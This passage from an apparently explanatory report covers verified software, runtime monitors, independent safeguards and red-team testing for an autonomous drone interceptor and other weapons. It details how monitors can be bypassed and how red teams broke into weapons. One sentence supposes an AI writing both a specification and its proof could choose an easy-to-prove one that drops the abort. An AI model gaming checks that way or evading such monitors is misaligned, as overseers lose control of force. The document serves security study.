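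Programmers can also avoid most buffer overflows by using a memory-safe language such as Rust. Rust's compiler rejects many unsafe programs, and checks built into the finished program stop it before it writes outside a buffer, though stopping mid-engagement may be a problem. Rust cannot detect logic errors, so a program that checks a target against the wrong radius will still compile.

### What the seL4 proofs cover

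Formal verification can find logic errors if someone has written down what the program should do. Suppose the decision program must permit a shot only at 5,000 m or less, and it stores distances in metres as 16-bit numbers, which wrap around to zero after 65,535. An airliner 68,000 m away would then appear to be 2,464 m away and pass the check. Tests at distances up to 20 km would not reveal this error. A proof has to show that the program obeys the limit at every possible distance, so the attempt would fail at 65,536 m and the programmer would have to correct the code.

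The best-known verified kernel is seL4, a microkernel whose first proof Australian researchers completed in 2009. It contained 8,700 lines of the language C and 600 lines of assembler, which is code written directly as processor instructions, according to Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *seL4*. They wrote a specification of everything the kernel should do and proved that the C code never does anything else. A later proof extended this to the binary, the instructions that the processor actually runs. If *B* stands for the set of all possible behaviours, the two proofs together show that

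*B*(binary) ⊆ *B*(C code) ⊆ *B*(specification).

If the specification never allows the camera driver to write to the decision program's memory, the binary never allows it either. The researchers then proved that the specification enforces integrity and confidentiality between programs.

These proofs took a great deal of work. Fisher and colleagues report that the team spent two person-years designing and writing the kernel, 11 proving it correct and nine on methods and tools. The last two figures make up the 20 person-years usually quoted. The proof ran to about 480,000 lines, or 48 for each line of code. The verified kernel took 227 processor cycles to pass a message, only slightly more than the 206 a comparable unverified kernel took.

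According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proofs assume that the processor works to its specification, runs within its operating conditions, and has not been tampered with. An overheated processor or a chip altered in the factory could therefore break the separation without contradicting any proof. The proofs also leave out some assembler code and about 1,200 lines that start the kernel, and they assume the kernel manages the processor's caches correctly.

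Configuration is another source of error. The seL4 kernel enforces the permissions it is given, so if an engineer mistakenly lets the camera driver write to the launcher's memory, the kernel will allow it. The seL4 project has tools and proofs for setting up a system exactly as its designers described it, but someone still has to check that the description is correct.

The specification can also be wrong. The seL4 project warns that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". If the specification of the interceptor's decision program did not mention aborts, a program that ignored every abort could still be proved correct.

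Designers also have to check which processors the proofs cover. The company Proofcraft has completed the isolation proofs for 64-bit Arm processors, according to *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64*. Barry (2026) explained in a September talk that one difficulty arises when seL4 runs another operating system as a guest, because some of the guest's data can remain in the processor after the kernel switches to a different program. The proof had to show that no other program could learn that data.

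### The HACMS tests

A proof about a kernel does not show that a whole aircraft will resist attack. DARPA tested whole aircraft in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which used a small open-source quadcopter and the Little Bird. Before the researchers changed anything, a red team spent six weeks with the vehicles, their documentation and their source code. It found serious vulnerabilities in all of the vehicles. The team could connect to the quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its operator and take control of it.

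The researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software. They wrote much of it, including the flight control and radio code, in Ivory, a language they had designed to prevent memory errors. After 16 months the quadcopter had about 80,000 lines of what the programme called high-assurance code, and nearly all its original functions. The team had proved that the software was memory-safe and would discard any malformed or unauthenticated message. They had also proved that any valid message that reached the quadcopter would eventually affect the motors, but this proof does not cover jamming.

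In the next phase, the researchers added a second computer and ran seL4 on the one that handled missions and communications. One partition contained the verified radio code. The other contained Linux and an unverified camera program, because manufacturers can rarely replace all their software. Boeing arranged the Little Bird's software similarly.

| What the red team attacked | Access it received | Result |
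|---|---|---|
| Original quadcopter | Documents and source code, six weeks | Took control in flight |
| Rebuilt quadcopter | The same, attacking by radio | Could not break in |
| Both aircraft with seL4 | The same, plus administrator rights in the camera partition | Could disrupt the camera program, but could not leave the partition or disturb flight |

The camera test matters most for engagement limits because it assumes an intruder has already got in. The red team could run any code alongside the flight software. It destroyed the quadcopter's camera program in mid-flight, and the aircraft kept flying. DARPA later repeated the attack on the Little Bird in the air with two test pilots aboard, who noticed no difference from the original software.

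In the last phase, the researchers gave both aircraft a verified geofence, which overrides other software to keep the aircraft inside a set area. At the final demonstration, malicious software loaded by a disloyal maintenance worker or delivered inside a camera module could not make the Little Bird leave that area.

This is unusually good evidence, because the attackers knew the full design and had succeeded before the changes. But the programme excluded physical attacks and assumed the hardware was correct. An enemy with a captured weapon may also have years to attack it, rather than the six weeks these attackers had. The tests also can't show how much the proofs contributed. The original quadcopter had no security at all, so ordinary authentication would probably have stopped some of the first attacks. A verified geofence would not detect a false satellite signal either, because it checks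 only the aircraft's estimated position.

### From HACMS to PROVERS

According to Fisher, who had managed HACMS, the programme impressed Congress enough that the defence act for fiscal 2019 directed the Pentagon to study its methods. The same industrial team, led by the company now called Collins Aerospace, then worked on a DARPA programme named CASE. The seL4 Foundation's *Thank you Collins, Bronze sponsor of the seL4 Summit 2025* describes CASE's aim as designing systems to be resilient from the start. CASE also produced a framework for setting up systems on seL4 with verified configurations, which addresses one of the gaps in the kernel's proofs.

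HACMS relied on specialists, many with doctorates. Its current successor, a 42-month programme called Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems (PROVERS), is meant to let ordinary engineers do the work. Engineers who change verified code usually have to revise its proof too, and DARPA's *PROVERS* page lists reducing this "proof repair" as another goal. Collins leads one team, INSPECTA, whose tools combine Rust programs, largely automatic proofs about those programs, and seL4 underneath (Hardin, 2025). The team's planned test platforms included the US Army's launched effects (Collins Aerospace, 2024), which are drones that aircraft release in flight to scout, jam or attack.

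By 2025 the team had run existing software for a group of surveillance drones inside a virtual machine on seL4. A virtual machine is a partition that imitates a whole computer, so the engineers did not have to modify the drone software. Collins Aerospace (2025) reported that the software completed a simulated mission with several drones, using real autopilot hardware. This is encouraging for old weapons whose developers want to avoid rewriting the code. But the virtual machine confines the old software's flaws without removing them. If the decision to fire is made inside it, an intruder there could still make that decision.

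In May 2026 the team reported using language models to write parser specifications and memory-safe code. Collins Aerospace (2026) argued that people can inspect such specifications more easily than code. Adoption remains slow. Darren Cofer of Collins wrote for a July workshop that large technology companies now use formal methods in production, but that defence and aerospace companies still face barriers (Cofer (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning for Defense and Aerospace Systems*). The published results so far are mostly tools and demonstrations, and none shows a verified weapon used in combat.

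### Proofs written by AI

Few weapon programmes could spend 20 person-years verifying one component, and few people are qualified to do it. Fisher and colleagues cited a 2006 estimate of fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods worldwide. They also advised against verifying existing code, because its programmers had not written it with a proof in mind.

AI has weakened both objections. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (22 October 2026) announced that its model Claude had proved security properties of 123 existing open-source libraries. The project, with Anthropic's partner Theorem, took a few weeks. Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof, roughly 600,000 for a program of 18,000 processor instructions, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

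The proofs started from fuzz tests, in which a small program feeds a library huge numbers of varied inputs and checks for crashes. Claude proved for 239 such programs that no input under 64 MB would cause a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Testing could never establish this, because trying every possible input of just eight bytes, at a billion a second, would take about 585 years.

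The guarantee covers only the parts of each library that those test programs use. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) adds that the proofs describe single-threaded programs on a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux with a fixed amount of memory. Many weapons use other processors and run several threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time and can interfere with each other. Freedom from crashes is also a much weaker property than correctness, since a decision program could fire at every object in the sky without crashing. Claude proved more about some software, for instance that the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib follows its published standard.

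Nobody needs to read the 180 million lines. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that writing proofs suits language models because a small checking program rejects every invalid proof, so the model's mistakes do no harm. People do have to read the specification, because the checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved from constructing proofs to choosing specifications, models and assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, but other projects support their conclusion. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues, 2026), AI agents proved parts of the decompression library liblzma memory-safe over 1,595 sessions, while people kept control of the specifications.

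*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (jmason.ie, 2026) describes how Claude helped attack a compression program verified with the proof checker Lean. In 105 million runs, the application's own code produced no memory errors. The testing did find two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered, including one in the runtime, the supporting code the program depends on. This fits the experience with seL4 and suggests that attackers will concentrate on unverified code next to a verified program.

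For the interceptor, the best candidates for proof are the order checks, the decision program and the launcher control. Their specifications could fit on a few pages that a commander's staff and an engineer could review together. The recognition model is a poor candidate because nobody can write down exactly which images show a fixed-wing drone. An AI should not write both a specification and its proof without review, since it could choose a specification that is easy to prove but omits the abort.

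### Faster discovery and slow patches

AI that can reason about code this well can also find ways to attack it. Anthropic writes that AI can now easily find and exploit the bugs in most software. The company sells such models, but its own project supports at least the claim about finding bugs. OpenNET reports that Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library that parses structured text. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), which covers its flaw-reporting programme up to 2 November, notes that open-source maintainers, including volunteers, are receiving more security reports.

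Weapons often contain the same software libraries as civilian products, but the military usually cannot update them as fast. It has to test a patch with the rest of the weapon, approve and sign it, and install it on weapons that may be in storage or at sea. Meanwhile, adversaries can compare the publicly patched version with the old one to locate the flaw.

A simple formula shows how the delay adds up. If people discover *n* usable flaws in a weapon's software each year, and each stays open for *t* years, the average number open at any time is

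*n* × *t*.

Suppose researchers find four flaws a year in the interceptor's software and each patch takes nine months. On average, three known flaws are unpatched. If AI raises discovery to 20 a year and patches still take nine months, the number rises to 15. To bring it back to three, the military would have to install each patch within about eight weeks.

Defenders can use the same models before delivery, when they have the source code and the enemy does not yet have the weapon. This should remove many flaws early, although a military may be unable to send secret code to a commercial AI service and so may have to run a weaker model on its own computers. Old weapons are harder to protect because the supplier may have lost the source code or closed down. Proofs about compiled programs, like Anthropic's, could help there, but an enemy who has captured the weapon can analyse the same compiled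 program.

Galois, a company that worked on HACMS, argues in *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* that AI could make it practical to prove vulnerabilities absent, so security may no longer have to depend on racing to patch the next flaw. Galois sells this kind of work, and proofs will not soon cover everything in a weapon. In the meantime, separation lets the military decide which flaws are urgent. If a flaw is in the interceptor's camera driver and the driver cannot reach the launcher, the base may be able to keep using the weapon with a second sensor until the next scheduled update. But a flaw that lets an intruder control the decision program is a reason to disarm the interceptor at once.

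## Independent checks before force is released

Even with its software separated and partly proved, the interceptor has one decision program that can fire the launcher. If an intruder takes over that program, or its specification is wrong, nothing stops it from firing when it shouldn't. Engineers can add a runtime monitor, a small separate component that checks a system's actions as it runs and can block them. On the interceptor, the monitor would control the only wire to the launcher. It could block a shot that the rest of the software requested, but it could not choose a target or start an engagement.

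### Anderson's three demands

The idea goes back to a study for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The danger was a malicious user who wrote programs to take over the operating system. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, described a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. It has to meet three demands:

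1. The system always invokes it, with no way around.
2. Nobody can tamper with it.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson showed how a real system failed all three. The hardware of one Honeywell computer kept each user's program inside its own memory, but it suspended this check whenever the operating system was doing work for the user, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system could not serve as the monitor either, because it and its supporting software had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to verify, and testers had broken into it several times.

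An interceptor could fail in similar ways. If technicians can fire the launcher in a maintenance mode that skips the monitor, the monitor is not always invoked. To prevent tampering, designers can give the monitor its own processor, with memory that the other computers cannot write to.

Anderson also listed the conditions a reference monitor depends on, including correct identification of users, protected communications and working hardware. If the interceptor's monitor accepted a forged order, it would enforce the forged radius, so it has to check the order's signature itself rather than rely on the decision program.

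### What a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied monitors that can only watch a program's steps and halt the program before it breaks a rule. He proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties. A safety property, in this technical sense, is a rule that some bad thing never happens. Any violation occurs at a definite moment, and nothing later can undo it.

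The proof relies on the monitor's limited information, which covers only the current run of the program up to the present moment. If a program has broken a rule and might repair the damage later, the monitor must stop it, because the program might end before making the repair. If a violation can't be detected at any particular moment, the monitor has no point at which to intervene. The monitor also can't exactly enforce a rule such as "nobody can work out the defended radius by watching the interceptor", because that depends on what the interceptor would have done in another run with a different radius.

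"Never fire at an object more than 5 km from the base" is a safety property. "Shoot down every attacker eventually" is not, because at any moment the shot might still come. Adding a 100-second deadline makes the second rule a safety property, but the monitor still cannot enforce it, because halting a program does not stop the clock. Schneider gives the similar example of a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. A monitor that can only block shots can therefore restrict force but cannot guarantee a defence. Later researchers proved that monitors that can also insert or suppress actions can enforce some further rules.

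Several monitors used together enforce all their rules, so one team could build a monitor for time and another could build one for area. A monitor with a stricter rule also enforces every looser rule, but it may block shots that the looser rule permits.

Schneider's result also assumes that the monitor can stop the action. Locking the launcher cannot stop any of the interceptor's small drones that have already left it. Each drone therefore needs its own monitor that can make the warhead safe.

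### The interceptor's monitor as a state machine

Schneider wrote such rules as state machines. A state machine is always in one of a fixed set of states and changes state only when a listed condition holds. The monitor blocks any step the program attempts that the list does not allow. The interceptor's monitor could use four states. The launcher is locked in "safe" and "aborted." It is ready in "armed," but its firing circuit is open. In "cleared," the monitor closes the circuit for a single shot.

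| From | To | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Armed | A new order passes all five checks on its signature, authority, address, number and time |
| Armed | Cleared | The decision program requests a shot, and the monitor finds the object inside the area and within the permitted speeds |
| Cleared | Armed | The launcher has fired, half a second has passed, or the object no longer passes the checks |
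| Armed or cleared | Safe | The time window has closed |
| Any state | Aborted | A valid abort arrives |
| Aborted | Safe | A person turns a reset switch at the launcher |

If several conditions hold at once, the monitor handles an abort first and the closing of the window second. After a loss of power, it starts in "safe" unless it was in "aborted". It has to retain the "aborted" state without power, because otherwise anyone who could interrupt the power could cancel an abort.

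Suppose an intruder controls the decision program and requests a shot at midnight, when no order is in force. The monitor is in "safe", and the table has no transition from "safe" to "cleared", so the request has no effect. If the intruder waits for a valid order and requests a shot at an aircraft 7 km away, the monitor stays in "armed". The intruder can still choose any object that passes the checks, such as a friendly drone 3 km away.

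A machine this small comes close to meeting Anderson's third demand. It has four states and eight yes-or-no inputs: a new valid order, a valid abort, an open window, an object in the area, a permitted speed, a requested shot, a used or expired clearance, and the reset switch. A test program can try all 4 × 2⁸ = 1,024 combinations in a moment. The code that produces the inputs verifies signatures and calculates distances, so it is harder to check exhaustively and a better candidate for proof.

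The HALO Act, as published by the U.S. Senate, would require evaluators to determine whether any change to such a table (the weapon's "state transition matrix") after initial operational testing called for new operational tests of the whole system. If a weapon could not complete an engagement within its limits, it would have to stop the engagement until people had evaluated the problem. The reset switch has much the same purpose, since no software can move the monitor out of "aborted".

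### What the monitor cannot see

| Limit | What the monitor needs | Can it check? |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | The headquarters' public key and the last order number | Yes |
| Time | Its own clock | Yes |
| Area | The object's distance from the base | Yes, as accurately as its sensor allows |
| Speed | Two positions and the time between them | Yes, with the same qualification |
| Fixed-wing drones only | A recognition model | Roughly, by size and speed |
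| No civilian objects | Knowledge of who uses the object and why | No |

"Never fire at a civilian aircraft" is a safety property in Schneider's sense, because the violation happens at the moment of firing. The monitor still cannot enforce it, because no sensor measures whether something is civilian. A hobbyist's drone may have the same size, speed and shape as a military one. Designers could put a recognition model inside the monitor, but then nobody could fully verify the monitor.

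The formal rule may also leave out something its designers meant to include. Schneider's example is a rule that a program may not send messages after reading a file. The rule works only if its designers have identified every way to send a message, including obscure ones. The interceptor's designers must likewise find every route by which current can reach the firing circuit, including through the equipment that tests the circuit.

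### Simplex and the ASTM standard

A launcher stays in a safe condition when a monitor blocks a shot, but a flying drone may crash if its control commands are blocked, so its monitor needs a backup controller to switch to. The Simplex architecture provides one by pairing a complex controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple one that engineers have verified.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a program that sorts lists. Suppose engineers have a fast sorting program they cannot verify and a slow one they can. A small verified component lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, remove or change any, then checks the order in a single pass. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The final list is therefore correct whatever the fast program does. This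 method is practical because checking a sorted list is much easier than sorting one.

A flight command is harder to check, because it may be impossible to tell whether it is the right one. Simplex asks an easier question: after this command, could the simple controller still keep the aircraft safe? Let *V* be the set of conditions (position, speed, height and so on) from which it could. The rule is:

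Carry out the complex controller's command only if the aircraft will still be in *V* afterwards. Otherwise, switch to the simple controller.

If the aircraft starts in *V*, it stays there, because every command that passes the check keeps it in *V*, and so does the simple controller after a switch. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller is new and sophisticated, while its secondary controller uses methods from the Boeing 747 with more than 25 years of service. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary one can handle.

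The guarantee holds only if faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part, and the simple part always runs in time and works correctly despite the faults its designers planned for. An intruder threatens the first condition most, so Simplex depends on the kind of isolation that the seL4 proofs establish.

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) sets out this approach as a list of parts for uncrewed aircraft. The "complex function" may be machine learning, commercial software or a human pilot. An input manager screens incoming data, a safety monitor checks for unsafe behaviour, and a switch passes control to a recovery function when necessary. Designers must define a boundary the aircraft may never cross and an earlier threshold at which recovery begins.

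A drone may have to start turning back well before it reaches the edge of its area. Suppose one of the interceptor's drones chases a target towards the edge at 50 m/s, its monitor needs half a second to react, and its tightest turn has a radius of 250 m. The drone will fly 25 m before it begins to turn and then up to 250 m further outwards. Recovery therefore has to begin at least 275 m before the boundary, and earlier if the drone's position is uncertain.

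The standard also requires designers to calculate where the protection works. If *D*ₘ is the set of conditions in which some monitor can detect a problem, and *D*ᵣ the set in which some recovery function can deal with it, the system covers only

*D*ₘ ∩ *D*ᵣ,

the conditions that lie in both. A monitor that detects a problem too late for the drone to turn adds nothing to the coverage. ASTM also recommends setting an acceptable rate of false alarms and preventing rapid switching back and forth.

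The standard concerns flight safety and does not mention engagement limits. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that earlier runtime filters mostly prevented collisions and similar dangers to the vehicle. It proposes also checking whether a high-level command would leave a self-driving car able to avoid restricted regions, a check closer to what a weapon needs.

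### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16 fighters has the best service record of any such system, and ASTM uses it as its main example. The unverified complex function in this case is the pilot, who may become disoriented or lose consciousness in a hard turn. Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it takes control, pulls the aircraft up and returns control once the path is clear.

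*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, a page by the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), reports that the system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* puts the count at 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes one of the pilots, a trainee from an allied country who had passed out under high acceleration. AFRL attributes 75 per cent of F-16 deaths to flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground and estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these crashes. If both figures are right, it could prevent nearly three-quarters of F-16 deaths.

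The organisations that count the saves also developed the system, and some pilots might have recovered without it. Still, a pilot who is unconscious close to the ground has little other chance of surviving, so the saves are strong evidence that a narrow automatic check can correct human failure.

Auto GCAS is much weaker evidence about attacks, because no pilot is trying to defeat it. It relies on GPS and its terrain database, as AFRL notes, so a false position could make it fail to detect a mountain or pull up over flat ground. It can also wait until the last instant to act, because pulling up then still prevents a crash, whereas a weapon's monitor has to finish its checks before the weapon fires because a shot can't be undone.

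### Two signs of launch in a fuze

Weapons had independent safeguards long before they had computers. A fuze, the device that sets off a warhead, must not arm while people are storing, carrying or loading the weapon. *Proving Fuze Safety* (2024), a briefing published by the American defence industry association NDIA, reports that fuzes up to the First World War mostly relied on one safety mechanism, and that warheads were prone to going off unintentionally. In the Second World War, designers began to require two independent signs of launch before a fuze could arm. The briefing adds that most fuze safety rules were introduced because soldiers and civilians had been killed.

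The US military's current standard, MIL-STD-1316, *Fuze Design, Safety Criteria for* (2017), requires at least two independent safety features that respond to different physical conditions. At least one must respond to something that happens only after the weapon starts moving during launch. In an artillery shell, these conditions can be the violent acceleration in the barrel and the spin that the barrel's grooves produce. A shell that falls off a truck gets a jolt but does not spin fast enough to arm.

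Fuze engineers define independence strictly. Guidelines in another NDIA briefing require that the failure or subversion of one safety feature not affect the other. Speed and acceleration do not count as different conditions, because anything that accelerates a weapon also changes its speed. Separate sensors for the fuze and for guidance are also preferred.

Janow (2012), then chairman of the US Army's fuze safety board, described the plans for the current revision in *New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F*. Designers would have to isolate the safety features from everything else in the munition. Any component they could not isolate, including software, would count as part of the fuze and have to meet the same standard. Anderson had similarly concluded 40 years earlier that computer programs that can run without the reference monitor's checks become part of the security mechanism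 and need the same protection and verification.

A fuze does a different job from the interceptor's monitor. It detects that someone has launched the weapon, but not who ordered the launch or what the target is. Its advantage is that it relies on physical evidence such as a shell's spin, which an intruder in the decision program cannot produce in a stored shell by falsifying numbers in the computer's memory.

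### The arithmetic of independence

As with the radar and the camera, two independent safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 cases fail together about once in a million. Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures are common-cause failures, due to heat, a shared power supply or an intruder. If *p* is the failure rate of each safeguard and *β* (beta) the share of failures with a common cause, the chance that both fail is about

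*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)².

With *p* = 0.001 and *β* = 0.1, this is 0.0001 + 0.0000008, or about one in 10,000. The shared cause makes a joint failure 100 times as likely and accounts for nearly all of the risk. A third safeguard exposed to the same cause would leave the chance at about one in 10,000. If the designers instead cut the shared fraction of failures from a tenth to a hundredth, the chance would fall to about one in 91,000. Separating two safeguards would therefore usually reduce the risk more than adding a third.

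A monitor that uses the same sensors as the decision program can miss errors caused by false data from those sensors. Suppose the decision program requests a shot outside the limits once in 1,000 engagements, half of the time because of faulty software and half because of false sensor data. A perfectly programmed monitor with the same sensors would stop every request caused by the software but none caused by the data, so wrong shots would fall only to one in 2,000 engagements. If the monitor had its own sensor and failed independently in one case in 1,000, wrong shots would fall to one in a million.

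The monitor's sensor can be simpler than the main radar. The launcher stands at the base and the area is a circle, so a device that measures distance along the launcher's line of aim may be enough to check the 5 km limit. But it has to measure the same object that the decision program selected. Otherwise, if a bird crosses the line of aim at 2 km, the monitor might approve a shot at an aircraft beyond the limit.

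Each extra check can also block a shot that people wanted. If the monitor wrongly blocks 1 per cent of permitted shots, and 20 drones attack and each requires one shot, there is an 18 per cent chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) that it blocks at least one of those shots. Crews who have seen this happen may ask for a switch that turns the monitor off. The monitor would then no longer always be invoked, and an intruder could bypass it by operating the switch.

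### Built-in protected sites and symbols

Some researchers would also build fixed humanitarian limits into weapons. In *AI in Weapons*, Scholz and Galliott argue that a weapon should abort an attack if it unexpectedly detects a protected symbol such as the Red Cross, a protected site or a signal of surrender. They contrast this "minimally-just" AI with the roboticist Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor", which was meant to judge whether an attack is permissible under the laws of war, including whether the harm to civilians is proportionate. Their version does not attempt that judgement and can only stop an attack that people have ordered.

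In the notation for engagement limits, if *P* is the set of situations that involve a protected object, the weapon may fire only in situations in *S(c)* but not in *P*. The new limit cannot permit a shot that the commander excluded. Its errors therefore lead to missed targets, unless commanders come to rely on it and check their targets less carefully.

Recognising protective symbols takes very different technology from checking for protected sites. Checking a target against a list of hospital coordinates requires only a distance calculation, which a small monitor can do. Recognising a red cross on a dusty roof requires an image model, which nobody can verify completely. The model could still run outside the monitor and send it abort requests, because a false request could not cause a shot.

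Scholz and Galliott discuss the objection that fighters will paint red crosses on their own vehicles. They reply that this is illegal, and that armies could detect false markings by checking new ones with the Red Cross. Their weapon would also respond only to protected objects that its users did not expect, so staff who have already established that a marking is false can authorise the attack in advance. Staff can do this for a building they have watched for weeks, but not for a vehicle painted that morning.

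An adversary might also alter a genuine symbol so that the weapon fails to recognise it. Scholz and Galliott cite experiments in which marks that resembled wear made a classifier read stop signs as speed limit signs. They also cite later work in which detectors, which must first find the sign in a scene, still recognised it. They conclude that more research is necessary. They propose publishing the software and images so that researchers everywhere can test and improve them. This would help countries that cannot afford to develop their own, but it would also give adversaries the exact model to practise on.

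Lists of sites have other weaknesses. A field hospital may move after the crew loads the list, so the list needs an expiry date. It also needs a signature, because an intruder who deletes an entry removes that site's protection. An enemy who captures a weapon can read the list and park rocket launchers beside the sites on it. Under the law of war, a hospital can lose its protection, usually only after a warning, if fighters use it for acts harmful to their enemy, but a fixed constraint would still block the attack. A government could accept that restriction, or let a senior commander remove one entry with a signed order.

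For the interceptor, the equivalent of a protected symbol is the radio signal that airliners use to broadcast their identity and position. The monitor could block shots at any object that sends this signal. But the standard signal has no authentication, so an enemy could protect each attacking drone with a cheap transmitter. The monitor could check the broadcast against the object's measured size and speed, and ignore it if a supposed airliner is 3 m wide and flies at 180 km/h. However, a light aircraft may also carry such a transmitter and fly at that speed, so the people on board could be killed if its width is measured wrongly.

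## Testing a weapon's security over its life

Signature checks, separated programs and a runtime monitor protect the interceptor only if engineers built and connected them correctly. A forgotten maintenance port could let an attacker bypass all of them. Testers try to find such mistakes before an enemy does, first on paper, then with the designers' help, and finally by attacking the weapon as an enemy would. They must repeat much of this work whenever the weapon or its surroundings change.

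### From paper analysis to a red team

Testing can begin before the weapon exists. In a tabletop exercise, engineers, operators and security specialists study the design and trace attack paths, the sequences of steps an adversary could take from a point on the attack surface to an unacceptable outcome. On the interceptor, one path might run from a maintenance laptop through the radio driver to the decision program. The group judges how hard each step would be and which change would block the most paths. This can expose dangerous combinations of flaws. A weak password and a laptop that connects to two networks might each count as a moderate risk, but together they could give an intruder a route to the launcher.

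The exercise is cheap, and changing a drawing costs far less than changing a finished weapon. But the participants can analyse the weapon only as they understand it. If nobody remembers that the supplier left a test connector on the circuit board, they will not consider an attack that starts there.

Once working hardware exists, testers work with its designers to find vulnerabilities. They receive documents, user accounts and often source code, and they examine every connection they can find. This access lets them cover more of the weapon per day than an outsider could. They produce a list of flaws for engineers to fix, but the list does not show how much an enemy could achieve with those flaws or whether the crew would notice an attack.

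A red-team assessment addresses both questions. The red team gets a goal, such as making the interceptor accept a radius of 50 km, and uses methods that intelligence staff attribute to a real opponent. An ordinary crew operates the weapon while the weapon's usual network defenders try to detect and stop the attack. The test can reveal little about parts the red team did not need to attack. If the team gets in through the radio in two days, it has no reason to try the navigation receiver.

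The US Navy is following this sequence with its Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, which flies to a set point and then uses its own sensors to find a ship. The Pentagon's independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), oversees the work. According to its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the Navy completed a cooperative assessment in May 2025 and expected to carry out an adversarial one in the last quarter of that year. The Navy had also fired seven missiles at a moving target in March. All flight tests to that point had taken place in benign conditions, so the evaluation depends on simulation for more realistic ones.

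### GAO's 2018 review

GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), the best-known public evidence about what such tests find, reports that nearly all the major weapons under development that underwent operational tests from 2012 to 2017 had vulnerabilities serious enough to threaten their missions. The auditors did not attack any weapons themselves, but read security test reports from those years on selected weapons, including at least one from each military service, and interviewed testers and nine programme offices.

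A two-person team took an hour to get into a weapon system and a day to gain full control of it. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several teams looked up the default passwords for commercial software online, and nobody had changed them. As a test official told GAO, these times are a poor measure of security, because an adversary who can spend months on an attack hardly cares whether a password takes hours or days to break. But the times do show that the testers needed little skill or equipment.

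One test team made a message appear on users' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue. Another took over the operators' terminals, and could see their screens in real time and manipulate the system. The takeover is the most worrying case for engagement limits, because operators need their terminals to abort an engagement.

Weapon programmes did not always fix the vulnerabilities that testers found. One programme had corrected only 1 of 20 vulnerabilities from an earlier assessment, and testers used the same ones to take control of the weapon again. Officials said they had identified a solution but had not implemented it because of contractor error.

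Crews often failed to notice the attacks. One team worked undetected for several weeks, and another went unnoticed even though it was deliberately "noisy". One weapon's intrusion alarm was always red, so its operators had learned to ignore it. Poor reliability can also hide an intrusion. When a team rebooted another system, its operators did not suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal.

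Some programme officials dismissed the results as unrealistic because the testers had more information and access than an enemy would. Testers and the National Security Agency replied that the extra information makes up for an enemy's greater time and money. Their argument is convincing, since one team had only 41 hours with its weapon. The tests also left out counterfeit parts and, in at least one case, the contractor's own networks. GAO concluded that the known vulnerabilities were probably a small fraction of the total.

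The review cannot show how many weapons in service were vulnerable. GAO did not choose its sample at random, and engineers may have fixed some of the flaws before the military received the weapons. None of the published examples describes a weapon firing outside its limits.

### Test results since 2018

Survivability may have improved recently, but the latest figures are hard to compare with earlier ones. In fiscal 2025 DOT&E judged 6 of 12 systems survivable, 4 not survivable and 2 partly survivable. Cyber vulnerabilities were the main cause of the poor results. In the previous nine years it judged only 40 of 132 systems survivable, or 30 per cent. Even if the true rate had stayed at 30 per cent, there would be about a 12 per cent chance of 6 or more of 12 systems passing. The systems also differ from year to year, and survivability covers physical threats as well as cyber-attacks.

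The office's Cyber Assessment Program provides better evidence of progress. It supported more than 70 assessments in fiscal 2025, mostly of military commands and their networks, and its staff observed that red teams were finding it harder to get in and stay in. The program also ran six longer campaigns in which red teams kept their access to networks over time, which partly addresses the old criticism that tests were too short.

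Stronger defences may not be the only reason the red teams had more trouble, because the office also reported that the teams need more resources. In fiscal 2019, DOT&E's *Cyber Assessments* described a widening gap between the Pentagon's red teams and hostile states. Three years later, DOT&E wrote that shortages of staff and resources still limited the teams' ability to imitate such states. In fiscal 2023, however, even relatively simple cyberattacks delivered by radio disrupted critical missions, according to DOT&E.

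DOT&E considered the testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations in fiscal 2025, partly adequate in 6 and inadequate in 4. Among the limitations, cyber testers were not allowed to test some networks and subsystems.

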